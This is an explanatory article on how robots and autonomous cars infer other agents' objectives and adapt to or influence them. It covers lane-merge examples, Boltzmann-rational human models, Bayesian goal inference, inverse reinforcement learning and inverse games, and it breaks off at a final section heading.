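# How robots model other agents' objectives to adapt to them and influence them

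## What it means for a robot to adapt to and influence another agent

Human–robot interaction studies robots that work with or near people. People complicate a robot's planning because they have their own goals and react to what the robot does. A robot can adapt to another agent by changing its own behaviour to suit what it predicts the agent will do. It can also influence the agent by acting so that the agent's behaviour shifts in a way that raises the robot's own reward. Both require some model of the other agent, which is usually a person but may be another machine. Researchers call the robot whose decisions they are designing the ego agent. The standard example is a car changing lanes.

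### One merge, three designs

An autonomous car's lane is about to end, so it has to merge into the next lane. A human driver is a little way behind in that lane, and the traffic is dense enough that no large gap is coming.

The traditional design treats the driver as a moving obstacle. The car extrapolates the driver's path and plans to stay out of the way. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, observed that this tends to make the car's driving defensive and opaque. In heavy traffic the car may not move at all. Dragan (2017), in *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action*, described cars that never merge onto a highway or that get stuck at four-way stops. Roboticists who work on crowd navigation call this failure the "freezing robot problem". According to *Robot navigation in dense human crowds*,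 past a certain level of complexity the planner judges every forward path unsafe and the robot stops.

Too much deference also causes practical problems. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, drew complaints because its cars hesitated excessively when merging, according to electrive's *El estilo de conducción de Waymo da un giro* (2025). The company then made its cars "confidently assertive", and one of its product directors explained that overly passive cars can disrupt traffic, according to WRVO's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025). In November 2026 California barred the cars from its freeways after a string of incidents, and Waymo suspended freeway driving nationwide, according to Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*. In one of those incidents, a car tried to drive past a rolling police road block, which has no obvious connection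 with the more assertive style.

A second design predicts what the driver will do and adapts to it. The forecast may be very good. A model trained on many hours of traffic might detect that this driver is already slowing down, and the car can time its move accordingly. This kind of adaptation is useful. Dragan reports an online experiment in which 234 people solved route-planning puzzles together with a robot avatar. In one condition, the robot computed the best joint plan at the start and followed its part throughout, while in another it recomputed the plan each time the person reached a target. Teams with the replanning robot finished significantly faster.

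But the forecast in this second design doesn't depend on what the car decides to do. If the other driver would brake only after seeing the car start to move over, the forecast doesn't include braking, and the car waits for a gap that its own movement would have opened. A more accurate forecast of the same kind does not help. According to *INTERACT* (Distelzweig, Look and colleagues, 2026), most modular driving systems still predict first and plan second.

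In the third design, the car predicts how the driver would respond to each move it is considering, then chooses the move with the best predicted outcome. In a merging example from a poster by Sadigh and colleagues, such a car merges ahead of the human driver because it predicts that the driver will brake, while a car that treats the driver as an obstacle merges behind.

*Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (Mustafa, Bouzidi and colleagues, 2026) measures the benefit of modelling other drivers' reactions by comparing planners in a driving simulator, where the simulated drivers ranged from cooperative to uncooperative. All the planners used the same prediction network. When the car had to merge into an occupied adjacent lane, the planner that predicted first and planned second succeeded in 37.5 percent of runs. Three simplified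 planners that modelled reactions succeeded in 56 to 63 percent, and the full method in 75 percent. The samples are tiny, and the percentages fit 16 runs rather than the 20 that the paper reports, so the ordering is more reliable than the exact figures.

In a second test in the same paper, the car merged from an on-ramp. The three simplified planners collided in 15 to 25 percent of runs because they overestimated how likely the approaching driver was to yield, a characteristic fault of the reaction-aware design. The predict-then-plan car collided in 10 percent. The full method, which accounted for several possible responses and how the car's own movement would help tell them apart, had no collisions.

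Not every situation calls for the third design. A plain forecast is enough when other drivers would do much the same thing whatever the car does. Distelzweig and colleagues tested different predictors in their planner, changing nothing else. On 30 simulated lane changes, using a predictor that ignored the car's plan lowered the driving score by 4.4 points out of 100, mostly because the car made less progress. On a broader set of difficult scenarios, it made no real difference (the score was 0.14 points higher).

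### Two agents, two objectives

The formal version of the merge has few ingredients. Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, write the joint state as s = (s_R, s_H), where s_R is the robot's part and s_H the human's. For two cars these are positions and headings. At each time step the robot takes an action a_R and the human an action a_H, here steering and acceleration, and the next state depends on both:

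s(t+1) = f(s(t), a_R(t), a_H(t))

Each agent has an objective, or reward function, which scores states by how much that agent wants them. The robot's is r_R(s, θ_R) and the human's is r_H(s, θ_H). The parameters θ set what matters to the agent and how much, such as how a driver weighs speed against distance from other cars. Each agent tries to maximize its total reward over the interaction. Both can see the state and each other's past actions, but each knows only its own θ. The two reward functions may be the same, in which case the agents are collaborating, or they may conflict or partly overlap. They partly overlap when two drivers each want to get ahead but also want to avoid a crash.

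Adaptation and influence matter only if the robot and the human are interdependent, meaning each one's reward depends on what the other does. A car alone on a road has nobody to adapt to, and it cannot influence a driver who is indifferent to it.

An agent's policy is the rule that gives its action, or the probabilities of its actions, in each situation. A best response is the action or policy that best achieves an agent's objective, given what the others do. Policies form a Nash equilibrium when each is a best response to the others, so no agent gains by changing only its own. The merge plausibly has two equilibria: the car goes and the driver yields, or the car waits and the driver keeps going. The definition doesn't determine which one will occur.

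A Stackelberg game removes that ambiguity by having a leader commit first and a follower then choose its best response. If the car leads, it solves one optimisation nested inside another. It computes the human's best response, BR(a_R), to each plan a_R, then picks the plan that maximises its total reward, R_R(a_R, BR(a_R)).

Dragan gives three reasons not to have the robot assume that the human solves the full game. First, the computation is intractable. Second, when the two reward functions differ, there are many equilibria, and the robot could not tell which one the person had in mind. Third, people do not make everyday decisions that way. Modelling the person as a follower who takes the robot's plan as given avoids the first two problems and may be closer to how people behave. However, it favours the robot, since a follower by definition accommodates the leader. Mustafa and colleagues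 trace the overconfidence of many reaction-aware planners to this assumption.

### Predicting people who make mistakes

Even a driver whose objective is known will not always choose the best action. The usual way to allow for this is to model the person as Boltzmann-rational, choosing each action a with probability

P(a) ∝ exp(β · Q(a))

Here Q(a) is the action's value to the person, meaning the total reward they can expect after taking it, and β sets how reliably they pick the better option. The choice is random at β = 0, and the best action becomes nearly certain as β grows. Suppose the car edges over and the driver can brake or hold speed, with braking worth one unit more to the driver. The driver then brakes with probability 0.73 if β = 1 and 0.95 if β = 3.

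The same formula lets the robot reason backwards, from what a person did to what that person wants. The robot holds a belief, which is a probability distribution over the possible values of θ_H, and revises it by Bayes' rule:

new belief in θ_H ∝ old belief in θ_H × probability of the observed action if θ_H were true

Suppose braking is worth one unit more than holding speed to an accommodating driver, and one unit less to a pushy driver. With β = 1, they brake with probabilities 0.73 and 0.27 respectively. If the car initially considers both types equally likely, seeing the driver brake once raises its probability that the driver is accommodating from 0.5 to 0.73, and seeing the driver brake again raises it to 0.88. With β = 3, seeing the driver brake once would raise it to 0.95. How quickly the car becomes confident therefore depends on how consistent it assumes people are, and a car that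 overestimates their consistency will infer too much from one action.

A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, models an agent that takes a sequence of actions while part of the state is hidden. It specifies the states, the actions, how states change, what the agent observes and what reward it receives. In the merge, the cars' positions are visible and the driver's θ_H is hidden. *Planning for Human-Robot Interaction*, a thesis from Carnegie Mellon University, applies POMDPs to social tasks by treating people's intentions as the hidden state. Because the robot cannot see the full state, it plans from its belief about that state, so an action can be worth taking partly for what it will reveal. For example, creeping toward the lane line shows whether the driver is inclined to let the car in. As Dragan notes, an exact solution would strike the best balance between gathering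 such information and using it, but exact solutions are intractable when states and actions are continuous, as they are for cars, so practical methods use approximations.

### What counts as influence

Almost anything a robot does will change something about how nearby people behave. Some researchers measure influence in just that sense, for example by removing the robot from the scene and checking whether the person acts differently. Sagheb and colleagues want a narrower notion. They start from a baseline robot policy and the policy that the human follows at the outset. A new robot policy is influential if it meets two conditions:

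1. The robot's expected total reward is higher than under its baseline policy.
2. The human follows a different policy from before when interacting with it.

In one example, a car's task is to keep a human driver at a safe speed. The car first plans to stay in the right lane while the human speeds along in the left. If it moves into the left lane instead and the human switches from aggressive to defensive driving, both conditions hold. If the human only swerved in surprise, the first condition would fail because the swerve wouldn't help the car's task. If the car adapted by finding a better moment to merge but the driver carried on as before, the second would fail because the car wouldn't have influenced the driver.

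Read strictly, the second condition would exclude the simplest case of influence, a single nudge that makes a driver yield. Sagheb and colleagues define a policy as a rule from the whole history of states and actions to the next action. A driver whose rule has always been "brake when someone cuts in" acts differently when a robot car cuts in, but still follows the same rule. In practice, researchers count both this immediate reaction and slower changes in the driver's habits as influence. The distinction becomes important when the same people meet the same robots repeatedly.

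Sagheb and colleagues also separate influence by action from influence by design. Influence by design uses features such as a robot's appearance, posture, apparent gender or transparency about what it is doing, which can make people more or less willing to cooperate. Spoken persuasion likewise differs from influence through physical task behaviour. Research on planning deals mainly with influence by action, in which the robot influences others through its ordinary movements, as when a car nudges toward a lane or a robot arm holds out a mug at a particular angle.

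Influence, as Sagheb and colleagues define it, may or may not help the person influenced. The mug is a case where it helps. In handover experiments that Dragan describes, people tended to take an object with whatever grip was comfortable at that moment, even if they then had to twist an arm awkwardly to put it down. The robot presented the object so that the convenient grip also suited the rest of the task. This changed what people did and raised the robot's reward, and it left people better off because that reward was their own comfort. In the simulated lane change in *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018), a selfish car merges into a small gap and the human has to brake. With some weight on courtesy, the car leaves a larger gap so the human doesn't have to brake hard, and with more weight the human can keep a steady speed. The selfish merge satisfies the definition as well as the handover does,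 because neither of its conditions concerns the human's reward. The definition also lacks the criteria needed to decide whether some influence amounts to manipulation.

### An environment that keeps changing

Adapting to and influencing another agent would be easier if that agent's policy never changed. The robot could then treat the agent as part of the environment, and the experience it collected would stay valid. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) points out that ordinary single-agent learning suffices in this case, even if the agent behaves randomly, as long as the probabilities are fixed.

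But other agents learn too, which makes the robot's environment non-stationary, meaning that the way the environment responds to the robot changes over time. *Dealing with Non-Stationarity in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) illustrates this with rock-paper-scissors. If one player favours paper, the other learns to favour scissors. The first player then notices and changes strategy, so what the second player learned no longer works, and the two may keep adapting to each other without settling.

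This breaks the Markov property, the assumption that the present state contains everything needed to predict the next one, and so removes the guarantees that standard learning algorithms will converge. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) points out that the best action can then differ between two occasions that look identical. On the road, for example, a driver who would have yielded last month may not yield now, even with the same gap and speeds. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) notes that a robot's results can also get worse while its own policy stays the same, because the other agents' policies have changed.

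θ_H can change as well as be hidden, which is a separate difficulty. More observation generally helps when θ_H is fixed, and the belief tends to settle on the truth, but old observations can mislead the robot if θ_H drifts. The merge planner in *Decision Making for Autonomous Driving in Interactive Merge Scenarios via Learning-based Prediction* (2023) faced a simulated driver who behaved normally for three seconds and then turned aggressive. Because the planner began each round from a belief that included the latest observations, it gave up the merge and braked to a stop near the end of the lane. It could adapt only after the driver changed, since it had no way of foreseeing the change.

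With people, the robot often causes the drift. The same paper suggests that drivers may become "combative" toward autonomous cars once such cars have a reputation for putting safety first. In driving experiments by Sagheb and colleagues, participants also adapted to a more aggressive car, yielding less as they grew used to it cutting in. Data on how people respond to a robot therefore depend on how the robot behaved when the data were collected, so changing a fleet's driving style partly invalidates its training set.

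### The parts of a working system

To handle the merge well, a robot needs sensors and software that estimate the joint state. It also needs a human model, which predicts what the person will do given the situation and the robot's own actions. In *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, Sadigh builds one by assuming that the driver's reward is a weighted sum of hand-chosen features, such as distance to the lane boundary and to other cars, and learning the weights from driving-simulator data. Others train a neural network on recorded traffic without specifying a reward. If people differ, the robot also needs a belief about the particular person it is interacting with and a rule for updating that belief during the encounter. If it will meet the same people again, it needs a model of how they change between encounters, which most systems lack.

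The planner must use the predictions within a fraction of a second, but a prediction that depends on the plan must in principle be recomputed for every plan under consideration. In Distelzweig and colleagues' system, one step of the predictor takes about 17 milliseconds and covers half a second of traffic, so a five-second forecast takes about 170 milliseconds. They therefore run the predictor for only five candidate manoeuvres, in parallel, and refine each one without rerunning it, on the assumption that drivers react to the general intent of a manoeuvre more than to its exact path. This assumption holds only for paths close to the original manoeuvre. When they removed the penalty for straying from it, the car made more progress, but its score for keeping a safe time to collision fell by more than six points.

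Finally, the system needs a limit on what the planner may do when the human model is wrong. A limit calculated from that same model gives weak protection. In Mustafa and colleagues' comparison, every planner carried a heavy penalty for exceeding a set probability of collision. The overconfident planners still crashed, because they estimated that probability from their mistaken prediction that the driver would yield, so the estimate was low.

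## Inferring what an agent wants from what it does

To predict how the driver in the next lane will respond, the merging car needs θ_H, the parameters of that driver's objective, which it has to estimate from how people drive. Inverse reinforcement learning recovers a reward function that explains observed behaviour, reversing reinforcement learning, which works out how to behave from a given reward function. In its basic form, it models one agent and treats everyone else as part of the surroundings, so it doesn't cover the harder case of several agents reacting to one another.

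Copying observed behaviour without inferring the reward behind it works badly in new situations. Rawat and Rust's (2026) survey, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describes a test on a simulated four-legged robot. When researchers disabled two of its legs, a controller trained by imitation failed completely, whereas a method that had recovered a reward function could use it to develop a new crawling gait. The merging car faces a similar problem, because it must predict reactions to moves that may not be in its recordings.

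### From demonstrations to weights

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, assumed that the demonstrator behaves optimally and looked for rewards that make the observed behaviour the best available. Far too many rewards fit, including a reward of zero everywhere, which makes all behaviour equally good. Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward that makes the observed behaviour better than the alternatives by the largest margin. But people make mistakes, such as taking wrong turns when driving, and sometimes no reward makes everything they did both optimal and clearly better than the alternatives.

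Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the demonstrator choose imperfectly. They describe each path ζ by its feature counts f(ζ), such as miles of highway and number of left turns. The path's reward is a weighted sum of these counts:

reward(ζ) = θ · f(ζ) = θ₁f₁(ζ) + θ₂f₂(ζ) + …

The weights θ are what the method has to find. It requires that the model, on average, collect the same feature counts as the demonstrator. Many probability distributions over paths would satisfy that, so Ziebart and colleagues take the one with the highest entropy, meaning the one that favours no path more than the data require. When actions have certain outcomes, it has the form

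P(ζ | θ) = exp(θ · f(ζ)) / Z(θ)

where Z(θ) makes the probabilities add up to one. This is the Boltzmann rule with β = 1, applied to whole paths instead of single actions. The best weights are those that make the demonstrated paths most probable, and the slope of the log-likelihood turns out to be simple:

slope = feature counts in the demonstrations − feature counts the model expects

The algorithm starts with a guess at the weights. It works backward from the destination to find how much exponentiated reward lies beyond each road segment, which gives the probability of every turn. It then works forward from the starting point to find how often a driver with those weights would use each segment. Adding up the segments' features in proportion to that use gives the model's expected feature counts. If the demonstrators use more highway than the model predicts, the algorithm raises the weight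 on highway. It repeats these steps until the expected counts match the demonstrators' counts. When each action has only one possible outcome, the search can't get stuck at a local maximum of the likelihood that is lower than the global one.

Suppose a driver has two routes that differ only in that one uses the highway, and takes the highway on three trips out of four. With a weight of zero on the highway, the model predicts that the driver will take it on half the trips. The driver's actual rate is 0.25 higher, so the weight rises until it reaches 1.10, the natural logarithm of 3, where the predicted rate is also three in four.

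Ziebart and colleagues tried the method on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, collected over 12 weeks. They described roads and turns with 22 features, trained the model on a fifth of the usable trips, and tested it on the other 7,403. Given a trip's start and end, the model's most likely route shared 78.8 percent of its distance with the route the driver took. Predicting the fastest route gave 72.4 percent. The improvement is modest, but the model used a single set of weights for all the drivers.

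A rival model that applied the Boltzmann rule turn by turn scored 77.3 percent. It can also assign different probabilities to equally good routes, a defect that matters for robots. Suppose three equally good routes lead to a destination, and two of them share their first turn. If the turn-by-turn rule values each turn by the best route that follows, it splits the probability evenly at the first junction. The route that branches off alone then gets 50 percent and the other two get 25 percent each, whereas the path model gives each route a third.

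Researchers have since worked at a much larger scale. Rawat and Rust report that a route-preference model with 360 million parameters, fitted to 110 million Google Maps trips, improved route quality by 16 to 24 percent. They know of no larger published application. Neural networks now often replace hand-chosen features, although the driving-simulator work by Sadigh and colleagues used the older weighted sum of such features.

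### Inferring a goal during the encounter

Weights learned from recorded traffic describe drivers in general. In the merge, the car has a few seconds of evidence about one driver, too little to fit a reward from scratch. It can instead start with a short list of candidate goals or objectives and update the probability of each as the driver acts.

This approach has roots in research on how people understand one another. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, proposed that an observer has a mental model of how a roughly rational agent would pursue each possible goal, and runs it in reverse with Bayes' rule:

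P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment)

The observer computes the first factor on the right by planning. For each goal, it works out what the agent would probably do, assuming Boltzmann noise in the agent's choices.

To test this, they showed 16 people animations of dots, described as aliens, moving through a simple maze with three marked goals. The animation paused partway, and the viewers rated how likely each goal was. A model in which the alien keeps one goal correlated with the ratings at 0.82. Letting the goal change raised the correlation to 0.97. A simple rule that considered only the latest move reached 0.96, so the full calculation added little for most paths. The full calculation helped when the latest moves were ambiguous but earlier ones were not. For example, some mazes had a gap in a wall that offered a shortcut to goal B. If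 the alien had walked around the wall instead, viewers still doubted several steps later that it wanted B. The study measured how well the model matched people's judgments, not whether either was correct about the goal.

A robot can use the same rule to tell drivers apart. Take β = 1 and two kinds of driver. A courteous driver values yielding at 2 and holding speed at 1. A hurried driver values yielding at 0 and holding at 2. Then

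P(yield | courteous) = e² / (e² + e¹) = 0.731

P(yield | hurried) = e⁰ / (e⁰ + e²) = 0.119

If the car starts out thinking both equally likely and sees the driver yield once, it gets

P(courteous | yield) = (0.731 × 0.5) / (0.731 × 0.5 + 0.119 × 0.5) = 0.86

A second yield raises the probability that the driver is courteous to 0.97. The belief also changes the car's forecast, from a 0.43 probability of a yield before any observation to 0.65 after seeing one. Holding speed is weaker evidence than yielding, because courteous drivers hold fairly often while hurried drivers seldom yield. Seeing the driver hold once would raise the probability of "hurried" only to 0.77.

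The calculation assumes that the driver's type never changes, which can make the car very slow to revise its estimate. After ten yields, the driver would have to hold sixteen times in a row before the car estimated that "hurried" was the more likely type. If the car instead allows a 25 percent chance, before each action, that the driver's type is redrawn at random with even odds, two holds are enough. But the car then never becomes quite certain of the type, no matter how many times the driver yields.

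Robots still use this kind of filter. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a person and a robot cooking together, with up to 30 possible meals. The robot considers several plausible ways of preparing each meal and averages the probabilities they give to the observed action, so an unusual order of steps does not count too heavily against the right meal. Like the first model from the maze study, this one assumes that the person never switches goals midway.

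The robot learns slowly if it only watches, because many recipes begin the same way. Pancakes and muffins both start with mixing batter. As long as two goals make the observed actions equally likely, Bayes' rule leaves their relative odds unchanged. Ziebart and colleagues had the same problem when predicting where taxis were going. In one example, a cab heading west was unlikely to be going to any of three destinations in the east, but its route so far did little to distinguish between two others, so the model had to rely mainly on how often taxis went to each. Ghose and colleagues instead have the robot steer the person toward a choice that will reveal the goal.

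### Many rewards explain the same behaviour

Even unlimited observation may not identify the reward. Boltzmann choices reveal only differences in value:

log(P(a) / P(b)) = β · (Q(a) − Q(b))

Adding 10 to both of the courteous driver's values therefore changes nothing. Multiplying the values by some positive factor and dividing β by the same factor also changes nothing. The taxi driver who takes the highway three times in four could have a weight of 1.10 and β = 1, or a weight of 2.20 and β = 0.5. These two ambiguities are fairly harmless because they don't affect the driver's ranking of the options.

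Reward shaping causes more trouble. Let h be any function that assigns a number to each state, and let γ be the discount factor, which sets how much a reward counts if it arrives one step later. The reward

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[h(next state)] − h(s)

produces exactly the same behaviour as r. Each state's h is added when the agent is about to enter the state and subtracted once it is there, so along a path the extra terms cancel, apart from one at the start that no choice can affect. The cancellation depends on how actions lead to next states. If that changes, r and r′ can predict different behaviour.

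A robot that alters its driving style causes such a change, because for the human driver the robot helps determine the next state. Suppose recordings show that drivers brake whenever an autonomous car edges into their lane. They may brake to avoid a collision, or they may simply like braking in that situation, and the recordings fit both explanations. If the car then starts backing off whenever a driver holds speed, drivers who brake to avoid a collision will learn to stop braking, while those who like braking will continue. Rawat and Rust give an extreme version of the second explanation, in which the reward for each action is the logarithm of how often people choose it, so it fits the data perfectly only by restating them.

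One remedy is to assume a value for the reward of one action in every state. Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study of serialized fiction in which the researchers set the value of quitting the story to zero and measured everything else against it. If such an assumption is wrong, the estimated rewards will be wrong even if the model fits perfectly. Another is to watch the same agent in two environments where actions have sufficiently different consequences, which can determine the reward up to a constant. For the merge, that might mean recording the same drivers around both timid and assertive cars.

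A researcher can also infer a set of possible rewards instead of a single one. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) keeps, for each demonstrator, every reward under which the demonstrator's behaviour falls short of optimal by no more than a given amount. Someone has to set that amount, which requires knowing in advance how far people fall short of acting optimally on their own preferences.

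### Separating preferences from mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone is not enough to infer what a person wants. They use the term "planner" for whatever turns a person's reward into behaviour, including all the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour that the planner and reward produce together, and any reward could explain any behaviour, given a suitable planner.

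With β = 1 and values of 2 for yielding and 1 for holding, the courteous driver yields with probability 0.731. A driver with every sign reversed has β = −1, so it tends to pick the worse option, and it values yielding at −2 and holding at −1. It also yields with probability 0.731. The two drivers behave identically even though the first prefers yielding and the second prefers holding. Observing them in more environments doesn't help, because their behavior would match there too.

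The usual response to this kind of ambiguity is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Reversing the signs of both adds almost nothing to that length. They also found that some absurd explanations are close to the simplest possible, such as that a person wants nothing and just happens to act this way. A realistic account of human biases is probably much longer, though they argue for this rather than prove it.

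An observer therefore has to make assumptions that can't come from observation, such as requiring β to be positive or assuming what the agent's reward is. Rawat and Rust mention a study of professional tennis players in which the researchers assumed that servers want to win the game. This let them infer what the servers believed about their chances with each kind of serve.

How much this ambiguity matters depends on what the robot is for. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer already knows the person's behaviour perfectly, so the ambiguity does not stop a car from predicting whether a driver will brake in familiar conditions. It matters more for a robot that acts on someone's behalf. A person who keeps burning the rice probably doesn't want burnt rice, and a kitchen robot that inferred otherwise would help with the wrong thing. If the robot assumes nothing about the planner, then whatever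 it does, there is some possible reward under which it loses at least half as much as it could in the worst case.

### Where the Boltzmann rule goes wrong

Even with a positive β, the Boltzmann rule can model people wrongly. It treats mistakes as random and large ones as rare, but people's mistakes are often systematic. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) lists several biases from psychology and behavioural economics, including excessive optimism, too much weight on the near future and an inflated sense of control over chance.

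A car can mistake a driver's exaggerated fear of rare events for courtesy. Suppose holding speed gains a driver 2 but carries a 1 percent chance of a crash worth −100, while yielding is worth 0. Holding is then worth 1 on average, and with β = 1 the driver yields with probability 0.27. A driver who treats the 1 percent as if it were 5 percent values holding at −3 and yields with probability 0.95. A car that assumes people judge risks accurately will conclude that this driver likes to yield. It will then wrongly expect the driver to yield in a slow queue, where a crash would do little harm and the driver has no reason to give way.

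Habits cause a different error because the standard model assumes that the random parts of successive choices are independent. Rawat and Rust call this assumption restrictive and attribute it to computational convenience. It let the car multiply the probabilities of two yields to reach 0.97. But if the driver just repeats their first choice, either type was certain to yield again, so the car's belief should have stayed at 0.86. Treating five such yields as independent would raise it to 0.9999.

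### What a wrong human model costs

A robot can badly misjudge a person's reward if it underestimates how steeply they discount the future. Suppose a person can stop at a nearby waypoint worth 1 or continue for five more steps to a goal worth 2. The person discounts each step by 0.7, so the goal feels worth 0.34, and with β = 1 they choose it about a third of the time. A robot that assumes a discount of 0.9 will infer from the same choices that the goal is worth 0.57, which is less than the waypoint, when the person values the goal twice as much as the waypoint.

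Hong and colleagues examined how large such errors can get. They first show that when actions are continuous, the squared error in the inferred reward parameters can exceed half the largest possible value, even if the true human policy is arbitrarily close to the assumed one. But the proof relies on a very contrived person, whose behaviour departs from the model only at the exact actions the robot recorded.

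Their second result sets a limit on the average error under milder conditions:

average squared error in θ ≤ (2 / c) × error in the human model

The error in the human model is the average KL divergence between the person's real and predicted action probabilities in the states the person visits. KL divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are. The constant c is positive if, roughly, an action that becomes less likely as a reward parameter rises does not become more likely again as the parameter rises further. When this condition holds, a better human model guarantees a tighter limit on the error in the reward.

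The guarantee can still be very loose. If people misjudge the consequences of their actions, Hong and colleagues bound the model error by the size of the misjudgment times a factor that depends on the problem. That factor is 1,000 for a problem with five actions, rewards of at most 1 and a discount factor of 0.9.

The experiments were more encouraging. In three small grid worlds, where 30 percent of moves went astray, simulated people either underestimated that randomness or gave too much weight to near rewards. In a Moon-landing game, simulated pilots misjudged the thrusters or were still learning to fly. Ten real people also played the game, and they tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a model to imitate the pooled players, then shifted the robot's human model step by step from near-optimal play toward that imitation. The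 error in the inferred reward fell as the robot's human model improved, and small model errors never produced disastrous rewards. However, the robot had only one unknown number to infer in each task, such as the position of the landing pad. A driver's objective has several weights, so a robot could more easily attribute the driver's behavior to the wrong one.

Other theoretical work is less encouraging. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how far a person's behaviour can depart from the standard models before the inference becomes faulty. Their later paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), found that very mild departures can cause very large errors in the inferred reward. These results don't directly contradict the more encouraging one from Hong and colleagues, which relies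 partly on the assumption that the data determine a unique reward.

### Better models, and noticing a bad fit

One response is to build the biases into the human model. In work that Hong and colleagues cite, researchers inferred people's mistaken beliefs about how a system moves, which made the learned reward more accurate. Other researchers have added sensitivity to risk. Inferring what someone wants can even be easier when they have a known bias than when they are a perfect expert. One reason is that their errors can show how much better one option is than another, as well as which is best. Researchers who tried to learn the biases themselves from data across sets of similar tasks concluded that this was difficult without prior knowledge of what the biases might be.

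A robot can also check whether any of its hypotheses fits the behavior it observes. Suppose a distracted driver yields in five encounters out of ten, more or less at random. The car considers only two types, courteous and hurried, and Bayes' rule gives "courteous" a probability of 0.96. But the ten choices are 3.3 times more likely under a coin toss than under the courteous type. Bayes' rule compares the hypotheses only with each other, so it can assign one a high probability even when both fit poorly.

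If the car also estimates β, the best estimate for either type is zero, which means that the car's account of what drivers value explains nothing about this one. Baker and colleagues' maze study shows a milder version of this effect. The model that allowed goals to change matched people's ratings best at β = 2, but the fixed-goal model matched them best at β = 0.5, because it could explain detours only as noise. A low estimate of β is therefore a reason to distrust the forecast, but it does not show whether the person is behaving erratically or pursuing something missing from the robot's list.

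## Inferring objectives when agents react to each other

While the autonomous car waits to merge, it watches two human drivers in the next lane, the front one doing 12 metres per second and the rear one 14. To infer what either driver wants, the car has to work out how they are affecting each other. The rear driver may want to go much faster but be holding back because of the car in front, in which case they will speed up as soon as the lane clears. The front driver may be going faster than they would like because of the car behind. A method that looks at each driver separately ignores these effects, so it might conclude that the rear driver likes to do 14.

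### Forward and inverse games

Give each driver a cost, which is a reward with its sign reversed, so that drivers try to keep it low:

rear driver's cost = (v_R − d_R)² + 3(v_R − v_F)²

front driver's cost = (v_F − d_F)² + 0.5(v_F − v_R)²

Here v_R and v_F are the speeds the two drivers choose, and d_R and d_F are the speeds they would choose on an empty road. The second term in each cost penalises a difference in speed, and this penalty is larger for the rear driver. If d_R = 20 and d_F = 11, the only Nash equilibrium is v_R = 14 and v_F = 12. Working out equilibrium behaviour from known objectives, as here, is called solving a forward game. Solving an inverse game means finding objectives that would make the observed behaviour an equilibrium.

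At an equilibrium, neither driver can lower their cost by changing speed slightly, so the slope of each cost with respect to that driver's own speed is zero:

(v_R − d_R) + 3(v_R − v_F) = 0

(v_F − d_F) + 0.5(v_F − v_R) = 0

Putting in the observed speeds gives back d_R = 20 and d_F = 11, whereas ignoring the interaction would have given 14 and 12.

This works because the example fixes the weights at 3 and 0.5. If the car doesn't know the rear driver's weight, a preferred speed of 17 with a weight of 1.5 explains the rear driver's speed of 14 as well as a preferred speed of 20 with a weight of 3. To tell these explanations apart, the car has to see how the rear driver responds when the front driver changes speed. If the front driver sped up to 16, the rear driver would drive at 16.4 under the first explanation and 17 under the second.

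### The estimation problem

Real drivers choose whole trajectories, and sensors measure them imperfectly. Peters, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2023), in *Online and Offline Learning of Player Objectives from Partial Observations*, pose the problem as follows:

choose θ, x and u to maximise p(y | x, u)

subject to (x, u) being a Nash equilibrium for the objectives θ

The observations y might be noisy measurements of position. From these, the observer has to estimate the true states of all the cars over time (x), their steering and acceleration (u), and the parameters of everyone's objectives (θ). If sensor errors follow a bell curve, maximising the likelihood means minimising the squared distance between the observed and estimated positions, with more weight on the more accurate measurements.

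Peters and colleagues replace the equilibrium requirement with the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which extend the zero slopes of the two-driver example to whole trajectories. For each driver i, they are

∇_x J_i + (∇_x F)ᵀ λ_i = 0

∇_{u_i} J_i + (∇_{u_i} F)ᵀ λ_i = 0

F(x, u) = 0

J_i is driver i's total cost, and F(x, u) = 0 means that the cars move as physics allows. The multipliers λ_i measure how much a small shift in the cars' states at one moment would change the driver's later costs. Together, the equations mean that no slight change in driver i's own steering or acceleration would lower that driver's total cost, given what the others do. They cover only slight changes, so a solution may be only a local equilibrium, where a driver could still lower their cost with a bigger change, such as passing on the other side.

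The conditions also assume that each driver chooses a whole sequence of actions at the start, which makes this an open-loop equilibrium. In practice, planners re-solve the game every fraction of a second, so the modelled drivers still react to events.

The problem is hard because unknowns multiply each other. In the two-driver example, 3(v_R − v_F) is easy to handle when the observer knows either the weight or the speeds, but here it has to estimate both. That makes the problem non-convex, so a search can settle on objectives that fit better than any similar ones but are not the best overall, and the answer can depend on the initial guess. As with a single agent, setting every weight to zero would explain any behaviour. Peters and colleagues rule this out in their worked example by keeping every weight above a positive minimum and making the weights add up to one.

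### Ways of solving it

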